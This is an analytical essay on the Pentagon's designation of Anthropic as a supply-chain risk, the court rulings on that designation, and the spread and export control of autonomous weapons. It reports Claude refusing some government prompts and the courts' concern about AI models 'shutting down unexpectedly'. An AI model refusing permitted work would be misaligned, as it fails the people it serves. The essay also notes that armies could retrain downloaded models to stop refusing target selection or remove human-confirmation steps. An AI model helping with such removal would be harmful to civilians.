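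Even without any interference, Claude could refuse a commander's request at a bad moment, because a model that has learned to refuse some requests may also refuse one nobody expected. Testing will catch common refusals but may miss rare ones. This worry and Anthropic's worry about letting models choose targets both stem from the models' unpredictability. But the risk of an unexpected refusal applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

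Contractual limits can also cause uncertainty. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The call would have been needed only for exceptions, not for permitted uses, and Lin's order mentions no plan to use Claude in air defence. Still, the arrangement would be poorly suited to fast combat, because an air-defence crew with less than a minute to react would have no time to call.

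It may also be unclear whether a limit applies at all, which a commander would want to know before launch. One example is the swarm that has to hunt for a scattered tank formation.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about precedent. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, on a "very real prospect of new red lines". A supplier could add limits once an army depends on it, but Anthropic had spent the previous months removing limits.

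### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other designation was made under an older law that covers only the military (10 U.S.C. 3252). Anthropic challenged it before Judge Lin in San Francisco, together with Trump's and Hegseth's social media orders.

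Both laws cover sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. They differ in who can pose the risk and in what else counts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What else counts | "Otherwise subvert" a system | Extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
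| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld, 2-1, on 25 September |

Lin suspended the measures before her with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the older law is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. The rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

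She also found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways, by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public and by not giving the company a chance to respond first. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a risk, but the summary probably omits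 a "not", because that was the majority's view.

Katsas relied on the word "manipulate", reasoning that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

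The dispute began over a contract, but this reasoning is about training. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved them. Lin also considered one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin viewed the refusals as a fault that Anthropic had quickly helped to fix and saw nothing to suggest malice.

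Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" far too broadly. The words around it describe sabotage and malice, so she would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike. National Law Review suggests that even a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay might qualify. The government must still find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" as meeting the last condition, so these requirements may do little to restrain a determined secretary.

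### Was it retaliation?

The different wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about free speech, since both applied the First Amendment to much the same events.

Lin relied on the timing of the accusation and on the government's own statements. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and granted the company clearances, and nobody called it a security risk until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. Lin inferred from this that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

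The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept doing business with it, and the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful uses".

Both explanations may be partly right. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth also tried to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. His own lawyers admitted that order had no basis in law. Lin was reviewing the order and Trump's angry post, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower designation. That difference may be one reason she saw more evidence of punishment.

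### The case since September

For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the federal government can still buy it. The ban covers products that contractors use "as part of the performance" of a contract. National Law Review asks whether that includes, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and expects some firms to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

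On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports four objections. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. It also argued that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier due process decisions and that the judges had overlooked evidence of retaliation.

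Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with Henderson's dissent, which describes a power over any contractor whose terms the government dislikes.

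In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request by early December. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling in California.

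### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If officials followed his January memo, new contracts with OpenAI, Google or xAI would let the Pentagon use those companies' models in autonomous weapons wherever the law allows.

A contract could include that clause and still come with technical safeguards. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the two sides had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was writing about a rival that had just won business that his company had lost. Lin's order quotes his memo but not OpenAI's contract, and it doesn't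 set out Google's or xAI's terms, so readers can't tell from it whether he was right.

Technical safeguards could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract did because software, unlike a contract, can block a request. But if OpenAI trains a model to refuse certain military tasks, it seems to be doing what the D.C. Circuit called manipulation. OpenAI would then be safe from designation mainly because the Pentagon was content with the arrangement.

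Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They cannot set their employers' terms, but a company that needs scarce engineers may give their views some weight.

### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

A company's refusal keeps one product out of autonomous weapons if the buyer is honest. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and a limit on autonomous warfare presumably still allowed software that recommends targets to a person. If an officer had removed the requirement for human approval, Anthropic might never have found out.

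Keeping every suitable product out is much harder, because the buyer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose four companies make a good enough model, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 41 per cent. If the government punishes the first to refuse, and each of the other three then has only a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all three do so is about 12 per cent. As in the race model, a company that is careful alone mostly loses its place to a company that isn't careful.

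Even four refusals might not be enough, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download, run and modify. Once an army has a copy, no supplier can block its use, and the army's engineers can try to retrain it if it refuses to choose targets. An army could also build its own model. Either might perform worse than the best commercial product, but many military tasks don't need the best, and some, such as terminal guidance, don't need a large language model.

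Refusal can still cause delay. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests officials did not expect to replace Claude immediately. Delay is useful if reliability is the real problem, because models and tests may improve in the meantime, but less so if the replacement is just as unreliable and its maker raises no objection.

A refusal also serves as a warning. When a developer says its model can't select targets safely, commanders have a selfish reason to listen. Legislators can cite the warning too, and unlike the developer, they can write a limit that applies to every company and to the Pentagon's own software.

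Refusing the Pentagon's demands hurts some companies more than others. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. But the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A small drone-software firm with one customer could not survive the same treatment. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar action without warning, and Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

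Suppliers that want to set limits on use may be unable to enforce those they write into a contract. They can enforce a limit by training it into the model, but the D.C. Circuit has given the government grounds to exclude suppliers that do this. NSPM-11 adds to the pressure on suppliers by banning supplier kill switches.

A supplier has the most leverage when it offers something its rivals don't. In April, a month after the designations, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

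## How autonomous weapons spread, and what export controls can reach

Anthropic could resist the Pentagon because the Pentagon could get Claude only from Anthropic. Similarly, a government can refuse an export licence only if a buyer needs something that has to cross its border and officials recognise what it is. Large drones still meet both conditions fairly well, but software and combat experience mostly don't.

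### Four channels

Autonomous weapons spread most visibly through the sale or gift of finished weapons. The exporting government can stop a drone before it ships, but after delivery it can only hold back spare parts, ammunition and support. One government's refusal also achieves little if others will sell. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, as saying that Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt supply drones to Sudan's army, and that networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the RSF, the paramilitary force fighting it. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, seven times as many as the year before.

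Commercial parts are harder to stop because the motors, cameras and radios in an attack drone are also used in drones that film weddings or spray crops. Makers, dealers and customs officers can block a sale if they know who the real buyer is, but they often don't. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid uptake of drones by Myanmar's armed groups partly to the wide availability of commercial components. Myanmar's army buys civilian technology too. According to DroneXL (2025), Conflict Armament Research found anti-jamming components from a European manufacturer in drones that the army had converted into weapons.

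Software can spread without a physical shipment. Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that training a complex algorithm may take a lot of computing power, but running the finished one takes far less. The developer can keep the code secret, and a government can require a licence to export it, but neither can do much once somebody has published or stolen it. For example, Google released its machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow to the public in 2015 and could not take back the copies now.

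Battlefield experience spreads through trainers, returning fighters and online videos. Finabel (2026), a European army cooperation body, traces how drone knowledge spread from armed groups in the Middle East to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State are working with Yemen's Houthi rebels to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. Myanmar's resistance has its own training hubs. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, find that domestic extremists are also taking ideas from the battlefield. Police can sometimes arrest a trainer, but this knowledge can spread without any official's approval.

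### The open letter and Horowitz's theory

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers announced that July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. It has since collected more than 34,000 signatures. The letter predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with developing them, an arms race would be virtually inevitable and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or expensive raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories thought terrorists and warlords would then eventually buy them on the black market.

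The prediction is about armed quadcopters that search for people by themselves. It explicitly excludes remotely piloted drones for which people choose the targets, so the spread of those drones does not confirm it.

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory gives more weight to the buyer. A military technology spreads quickly if it is cheap and does not force an armed force to reorganise, and slowly if it is expensive or disruptive. Technologies with a commercial market also usually spread faster. His example of slow spread is the aircraft carrier, which is expensive and very hard to operate, and which threatened the status of admirals who had built careers on battleships. Britain invented the carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carriers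 and failed.

The theory gave two forecasts for AI. If civilian companies led the research, military uses would spread fast and being first would bring little lasting advantage. If the important uses needed specialised military research or enormous computing power, rich states would keep their lead. Having two forecasts makes the theory harder to prove wrong than the letter, but it does identify which conditions to look for.

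### What happened in Libya

For years, the best-known candidate for the first autonomous attack on people involved the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government in Tripoli launched an offensive, with Turkish help, against Khalifa Haftar's forces. A UN panel of experts described the fighting a year later. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the main passages, along with a Verge article about what they prove.

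The panel wrote that larger armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous weapons and also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 struck without an operator. A weapon that doesn't require a link to an operator may still have one, and the panel's phrase "remotely engaged" could mean that somebody was in control. The panel's "or" also leaves unclear which weapon hit which convoy. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the drone could be used autonomously but doubted that anyone knew whether it had been. He noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle.

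The panel also did not state that an autonomous weapon killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which the next sentence of its text treats as knocked out. The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among his forces.

In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), Turkish military sources confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya several times. They maintained that it flew itself only as far as the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Ismail Demir also denied an autonomous attack, but said Turkey could field the capability. Demir and the military sources had an interest in denying such an attack, and the manufacturer had advertised machine learning that could respond to targets including a "person". The evidence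 shows that a drone sold as capable of autonomous attack took part in the battle, but it is still unknown whether it attacked autonomously.

The case is clearer as an example of failed export control. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Libya in 2011, but Turkey still brought in advanced weapons, which the panel judged decisive in Haftar's defeat in the west. More buyers have since bought the Kargu. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) cites Turkish news of a second export in June 2025.

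A Ukrainian drone developer has made a newer claim, that ten drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report of the claim, which Kyiv has not confirmed. As of August 2026 there was no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified* (2026). That can be true only if "fully autonomous" excludes older weapons such as Patriot in automatic mode.

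### Armed groups in 2025 and 2026

Piloted drones have spread widely among armed groups. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups, including insurgents, militias and drug cartels, that had used drones in an attack in the previous five years. Of these, 58 first did so in 2025. If the other 411 all started in the four years before that, an average of about 100 groups started each year, so the number starting each year may have been falling even as attacks increased.

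Colombia's defence ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian. Another count in the same article is lower, at 149 for 2025, but also shows a steep rise. Myanmar's resistance groups have carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes since December 2021, according to ACLED's *The War From the Sky*. In Africa, analysts recorded nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has taken part in more than 100 cases of drone violence across the Sahel in three years. In the Middle East, groups aligned with Iran have used FPV drones against American forces, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *One‑way attack drones* (2026).

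None of these counts separates piloted drones from autonomous ones, and none of the accounts documents an armed group using a drone that chose its own target. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat* comes closest, quoting an analyst who describes fighters using offline AI tools to help drones avoid jamming and detection. But the tool he names, Mistral, is a language model that the fighters also use for press releases, and he does not describe it selecting targets.

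Some cases may go undetected, because investigators sometimes can't even tell whether a drone was involved. After Islamic State fighters attacked the airport in Niger's capital in January 2026, some reports described drones carrying explosives, while others described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*).

So far the record fits Horowitz's theory better than the letter's warning. Cheap, precise flying weapons did reach insurgents and gangs, much as the signatories feared, but these are piloted weapons, which the letter excluded. Myanmar fits the theory especially well. The resistance had no air force to reorganise and took up commercial drones first, but its advantage was temporary because anyone can buy the technology. By July 2025 the army was closing the gap, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone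 warfare* (2025).

The theory is less able to explain why armed groups have not moved on to autonomy. Terminal guidance modules are cheap and easy to learn, so neither money nor organisation seems to be much of an obstacle. More likely, armed groups don't need autonomy. A group attacking a rural police station that has no jammers can do well enough with a human pilot. If police and armies respond by buying jammers, armed groups will have the same reason to automate that Ukraine and Russia had, and the letter's prediction could still come true later.

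*Engines of Power* argues instead that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI change armed forces slowly and favour those with a strong industrial base. That may well be true of AI used across a whole army, but it is less convincing for a single guidance module that a small company can make.

### What the controls cover

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement, begun in 1987, through which 35 countries try to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members agree on a common export control list and apply it through their own laws. The list has two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I includes drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members should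 nearly always refuse to export them. Category II includes other drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, however much they can carry, and members have more freedom to approve their export.

The large American Reaper drone is in Category I. The Iranian Shahed-136 can fly up to 2,000 kilometres but carries much less than 500 kilograms, so by this test it belongs in Category II. A small FPV drone falls below both range limits. A catch-all rule covers unlisted goods, but only when they may be meant for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't cover a drone that picks its own targets and carries an ordinary explosive charge.

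The United States has twice loosened its own application of these rules. In 2020 it began treating some Category I drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an American official said the aim was to stop ceding the market to Turkey and China, and that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform and treats the spread of American drones and missiles to chosen partners as part of the solution. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could later help justify relaxing them for missiles.

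The change does have some benefit for control over autonomy, because officials who review sales case by case can ask what a drone's software is allowed to do. Limits on range and payload never require them to ask this, and neither does the announced policy.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, need consensus to change its control lists, but each makes its own licensing decisions. The munitions list includes software and drones of any size that are specially designed for military use. The dual-use list covers civilian drones mainly according to how long they can fly out of the operator's sight. The threshold is an hour, or half an hour if the drone can also cope with strong gusts. This control therefore doesn't cover a commercial quadcopter that flies for 25 minutes, unless someone converts it into a weapon.

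China belongs to neither group, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines. Its own controls matter more for small drones because it makes so many of the parts. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for certain long-endurance drones, engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and barred exporters from knowingly selling other civilian drones for military use. A year later it tightened the controls on some components and dropped temporary restrictions on some consumer drones. The ban on military sales also covers drones below the technical thresholds, but it applies only if the exporter knows about the military use, and a dealer in a third country can claim the drones are for farming.

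*Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement cover only parts of the threat, and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

### An update after the sale

Suppose a company sells a foreign army 500 loitering munitions with a range of 100 kilometres. The software requires an operator to confirm every target. The company's government checks the buyer and approves the sale. A year later, the army wants to remove the confirmation step.

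The munitions' range is too short for the MTCR's limits. If the company writes the update, a Wassenaar member should treat it as military software and require a licence. But if the army's own engineers change the code, perhaps using published image-recognition software, nothing crosses a border and nobody applies for a licence. An inspector at the depot would still count 500 munitions with the same wings, motors and warheads.

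Horowitz pointed out in 2018 that an autonomous Reaper would differ from the piloted one in its software but look the same from outside. Zachary Kallenborn said much the same of the Turkish drone: "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Anyone verifying a treaty would also have difficulty telling the two versions apart. According to Small Wars Journal, armed forces themselves write rules for an asset when they buy it, and did not plan for an update a week later that greatly expands what it can do.

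A seller could ask the buyer to promise not to change the targeting software. The MTCR's guidelines already call for similar promises about some equipment that could help deliver weapons of mass destruction. But like Anthropic, the seller could not see what the customer did afterwards. If it locked the software instead, a buyer that shares the Pentagon's dislike of supplier controls would probably choose another seller.

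### How long the barriers last

There seems to be no good estimate of how much export controls alone delay the spread of autonomous weapons. How long different armed forces took to adopt other weapons gives a rough idea of which barriers matter.

| What spread | Time taken | Probable main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier operations to China | About 20 years to begin building real competence | Cost and organisation |
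| Small attack drones from Myanmar's resistance to parity with the army | About three and a half years | The army's slowness to adapt |
| Drone attacks in Colombia, from none to hundreds a year | Two years | Few obstacles |
| The Shahed-136 design to the American LUCAS drone | 18 months in the Pentagon's buying process | Engineering and procurement |
| Fibre-optic drones from Russia to mass use by Ukraine | Under a year and a half | Supply of parts |

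The LUCAS figure comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, which describes how the Pentagon reverse-engineered the Iranian drone and first used its copy against Iran in 2026. The example suggests that refusing to sell a simple drone delays a capable rival by perhaps one to two years, though a poorer state might take longer. Cost and organisation can delay the spread of a complicated weapon for decades, but autonomous drones don't have to be complicated.

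Controls have worked best on large drones. The United States has exported Category I drones to only four countries, all of them allies in the MTCR. But according to press and expert reports, China and the United Arab Emirates have also exported such drones, so American restraint probably had more effect on which countries sold them than on how many got them.

Controls on parts probably affect makers of small drones the way a price rise does. When the price of fibre-optic cable jumped in 2026, some Ukrainian makers switched to radio and satellite links. Despite China's restrictions, Ukraine was making millions of FPV drones a year by 2025. A determined state can pay more or redesign the drone, but a small armed group may have to wait for a cheaper source.

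It is too early to tell how far target-selection software will spread. Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, in February 2025. Eighteen months later, in August 2026, there was no documented case of an armed group using an equivalent. Low demand probably explains more of that delay than export controls do. Even so, governments can control such software most easily while only a few armies and companies have it, because its developers can keep the code secret and their governments know whom to license.

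## Whether a weapon can be prevented or only regulated

Export controls can slow the spread of a weapon after someone has built it. A more ambitious rule would stop states from building or using it at all. People who argue about such rules often misunderstand each other because they use the word "ban" for rules that forbid different acts.

### What a ban can forbid

A rule can forbid research, production, possession, transfer or use, and it can forbid one of these while allowing the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) divides past agreements in much the same way. The table shows what each rule would mean for a drone that selects human targets by itself.

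| Forbidden act | What the rule would stop | A rule of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training software to pick out people as targets | Bill Joy's proposal of 2000 |
| Production | Building the drone or installing the software | The 1997 landmine treaty |
| Possession | Keeping such drones in a depot | The 1997 landmine treaty |
| Transfer | Selling or giving the drone or its software to anyone | The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers |
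| Use | Launching the drone against people | The 1925 Geneva protocol on poison gas |

A ban on research would stop more harmless work than any other kind of ban. Software that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake could also help a drone recognise soldiers, so carmakers and rescue services would lose a great deal. A ban on use would not affect them, but it would let armies keep finished weapons, which a losing army would be tempted to use. Scharre and Lamberth think armies might have found it easier to refrain from gas attacks and from bombing cities if they had not already owned the weapons when war broke out.

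### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping dangerous technologies at the research stage. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, which governments can watch. The newer technologies mostly need knowledge, so a small group could do enormous damage with them. Their products might also copy themselves, so a single mistake could spread without limit.

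If building a weapon mainly takes knowledge, a government that waits until somebody has built it acts too late. Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment". Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, quotes his call to "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Joy took some encouragement from the American decision to give up biological weapons, and he wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the one doctors have.

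Joy traced his worries to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who disagreed with Joy's solution. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it, while those who could have designed defences stopped. He said a ban would also lead to deaths, because the same research produces treatments for cancer and other diseases. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide".

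Kurzweil's point about secrecy is convincing for research, since a few people with computers can train image-recognition software in private. It is less convincing for production, because an army that wants thousands of autonomous drones needs factories, test ranges and trained soldiers, and would have trouble hiding all of them. It hardly applies to use, which happens in front of the enemy, although the Kargu-2 case shows that outsiders may still be unable to tell whether a drone chose its own target.

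The medical argument has the same limits. Banning armies from launching drones that hunt people would take nothing away from hospitals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans substances by purpose so that medical use stays lawful. Kurzweil himself accepted some narrow prohibitions, such as one on nanomachines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy therefore disagreed mainly about how much research to give up.

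Joy's case is also weaker for drones than for the technologies he feared most. A drone cannot copy itself, so a faulty one does limited damage, and governments have time to learn about the technology before they decide what to forbid.

### A treaty now, or rules that grow gradually

Modern campaigners have usually asked for less than Joy did. In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched a campaign against "killer robots". Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes the campaign's demand for "urgent action to preemptively ban" robots that select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaigners argued that a machine cannot take responsibility for a death, and that states would find these weapons harder to give up once their armies relied on them. They have since narrowed their demands and, like the ICRC, now want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people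 or that nobody can properly control, and to regulate the rest.

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), thought even a treaty of this kind would fail. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, with no obvious point at which to apply a ban. A drone might first land itself, then navigate, then evade missiles, and then take over part of the targeting. They also expected states that needed the speed of autonomous weapons to refuse to join, or to join and cheat. They preferred codes of conduct that develop gradually from existing principles of the law of war, as states review their weapons, publish their standards and copy each other's good practice.

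*Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, argued that a ban could do harm. It said it would be "morally wrong" not to pursue any reduction in the harms of war that automation might bring, and "especially pernicious" to ban research before anyone knew what the benefits were. The article did not oppose all regulation, and it denied that the United States wanted to take people out of targeting for its own sake.

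They were right that autonomy would advance in small steps. In Ukraine, software has taken over the last stretch of an attack, then detection, while a pilot usually still picks the target. But their argument about lost benefits applies mainly to a ban on research. A rule against letting machines choose targets would still allow the development of better sensors and guidance, which can make attacks more precise even when a person chooses every target.

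A different weakness of gradual rules is that they can also be loosened gradually. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is probably the most detailed code of the kind Anderson and Waxman had in mind, and a president needed only a memorandum to order a rewrite in 90 days. A treaty takes longer to make, but a state that wants to leave one usually has to give public notice and wait.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

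Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a more ambitious humanitarian argument. In work partly funded by the US Army, he claimed that robots might eventually follow the law of war better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. Soldiers shoot civilians out of fear, anger or revenge, and some American soldiers surveyed in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. A robot has none of these feelings. It has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed, and it can record what everyone on the battlefield does.

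Arkin proposed software called an ethical governor, which would sit between the targeting system and the weapon. Before each shot, it would check the proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the army's rules. It would then estimate the harm to civilians and compare it with the military value of the target. The weapon could fire only if the attack passed every check.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objected that machines could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter. The governor cannot correct such mistakes because it relies on sensor data. If the software mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle, the governor will classify the farmer as a lawful target and allow the shot. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but recognising a rifle is not enough to determine whether its owner is trying to surrender.

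Human Rights Watch argued that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. A soldier may refuse to shoot a child or fire into a crowd of fellow citizens, whereas a robot would do what its programmers intended. Some critics would object however accurate the weapons became, because they consider it an insult to human dignity for a machine to decide that a person should die.

The governor is also only a design limit, so an army that finds it inconvenient can remove it. Arkin compares a robot with a soldier but leaves out a third option: the same software could check a human pilot's choice and block an unlawful attack. This would give civilians much of the protection he promised without letting the machine choose whom to attack. An army that would not accept this check on its pilots would probably not keep it on its robots.

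No public trial seems to have compared robots and soldiers in realistic conditions, so Arkin's claim remains a prediction. He supported a moratorium that would allow research but forbid fielding such weapons until they could meet the legal standard. This position is closer to the campaigners' than his reputation suggests.

### The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the states party to the CCW agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used in battle. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), states had not banned a weapon before its use in battle since 1868. Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, which had pressed for the ban, and her account shows that much depended on a few words in the protocol.

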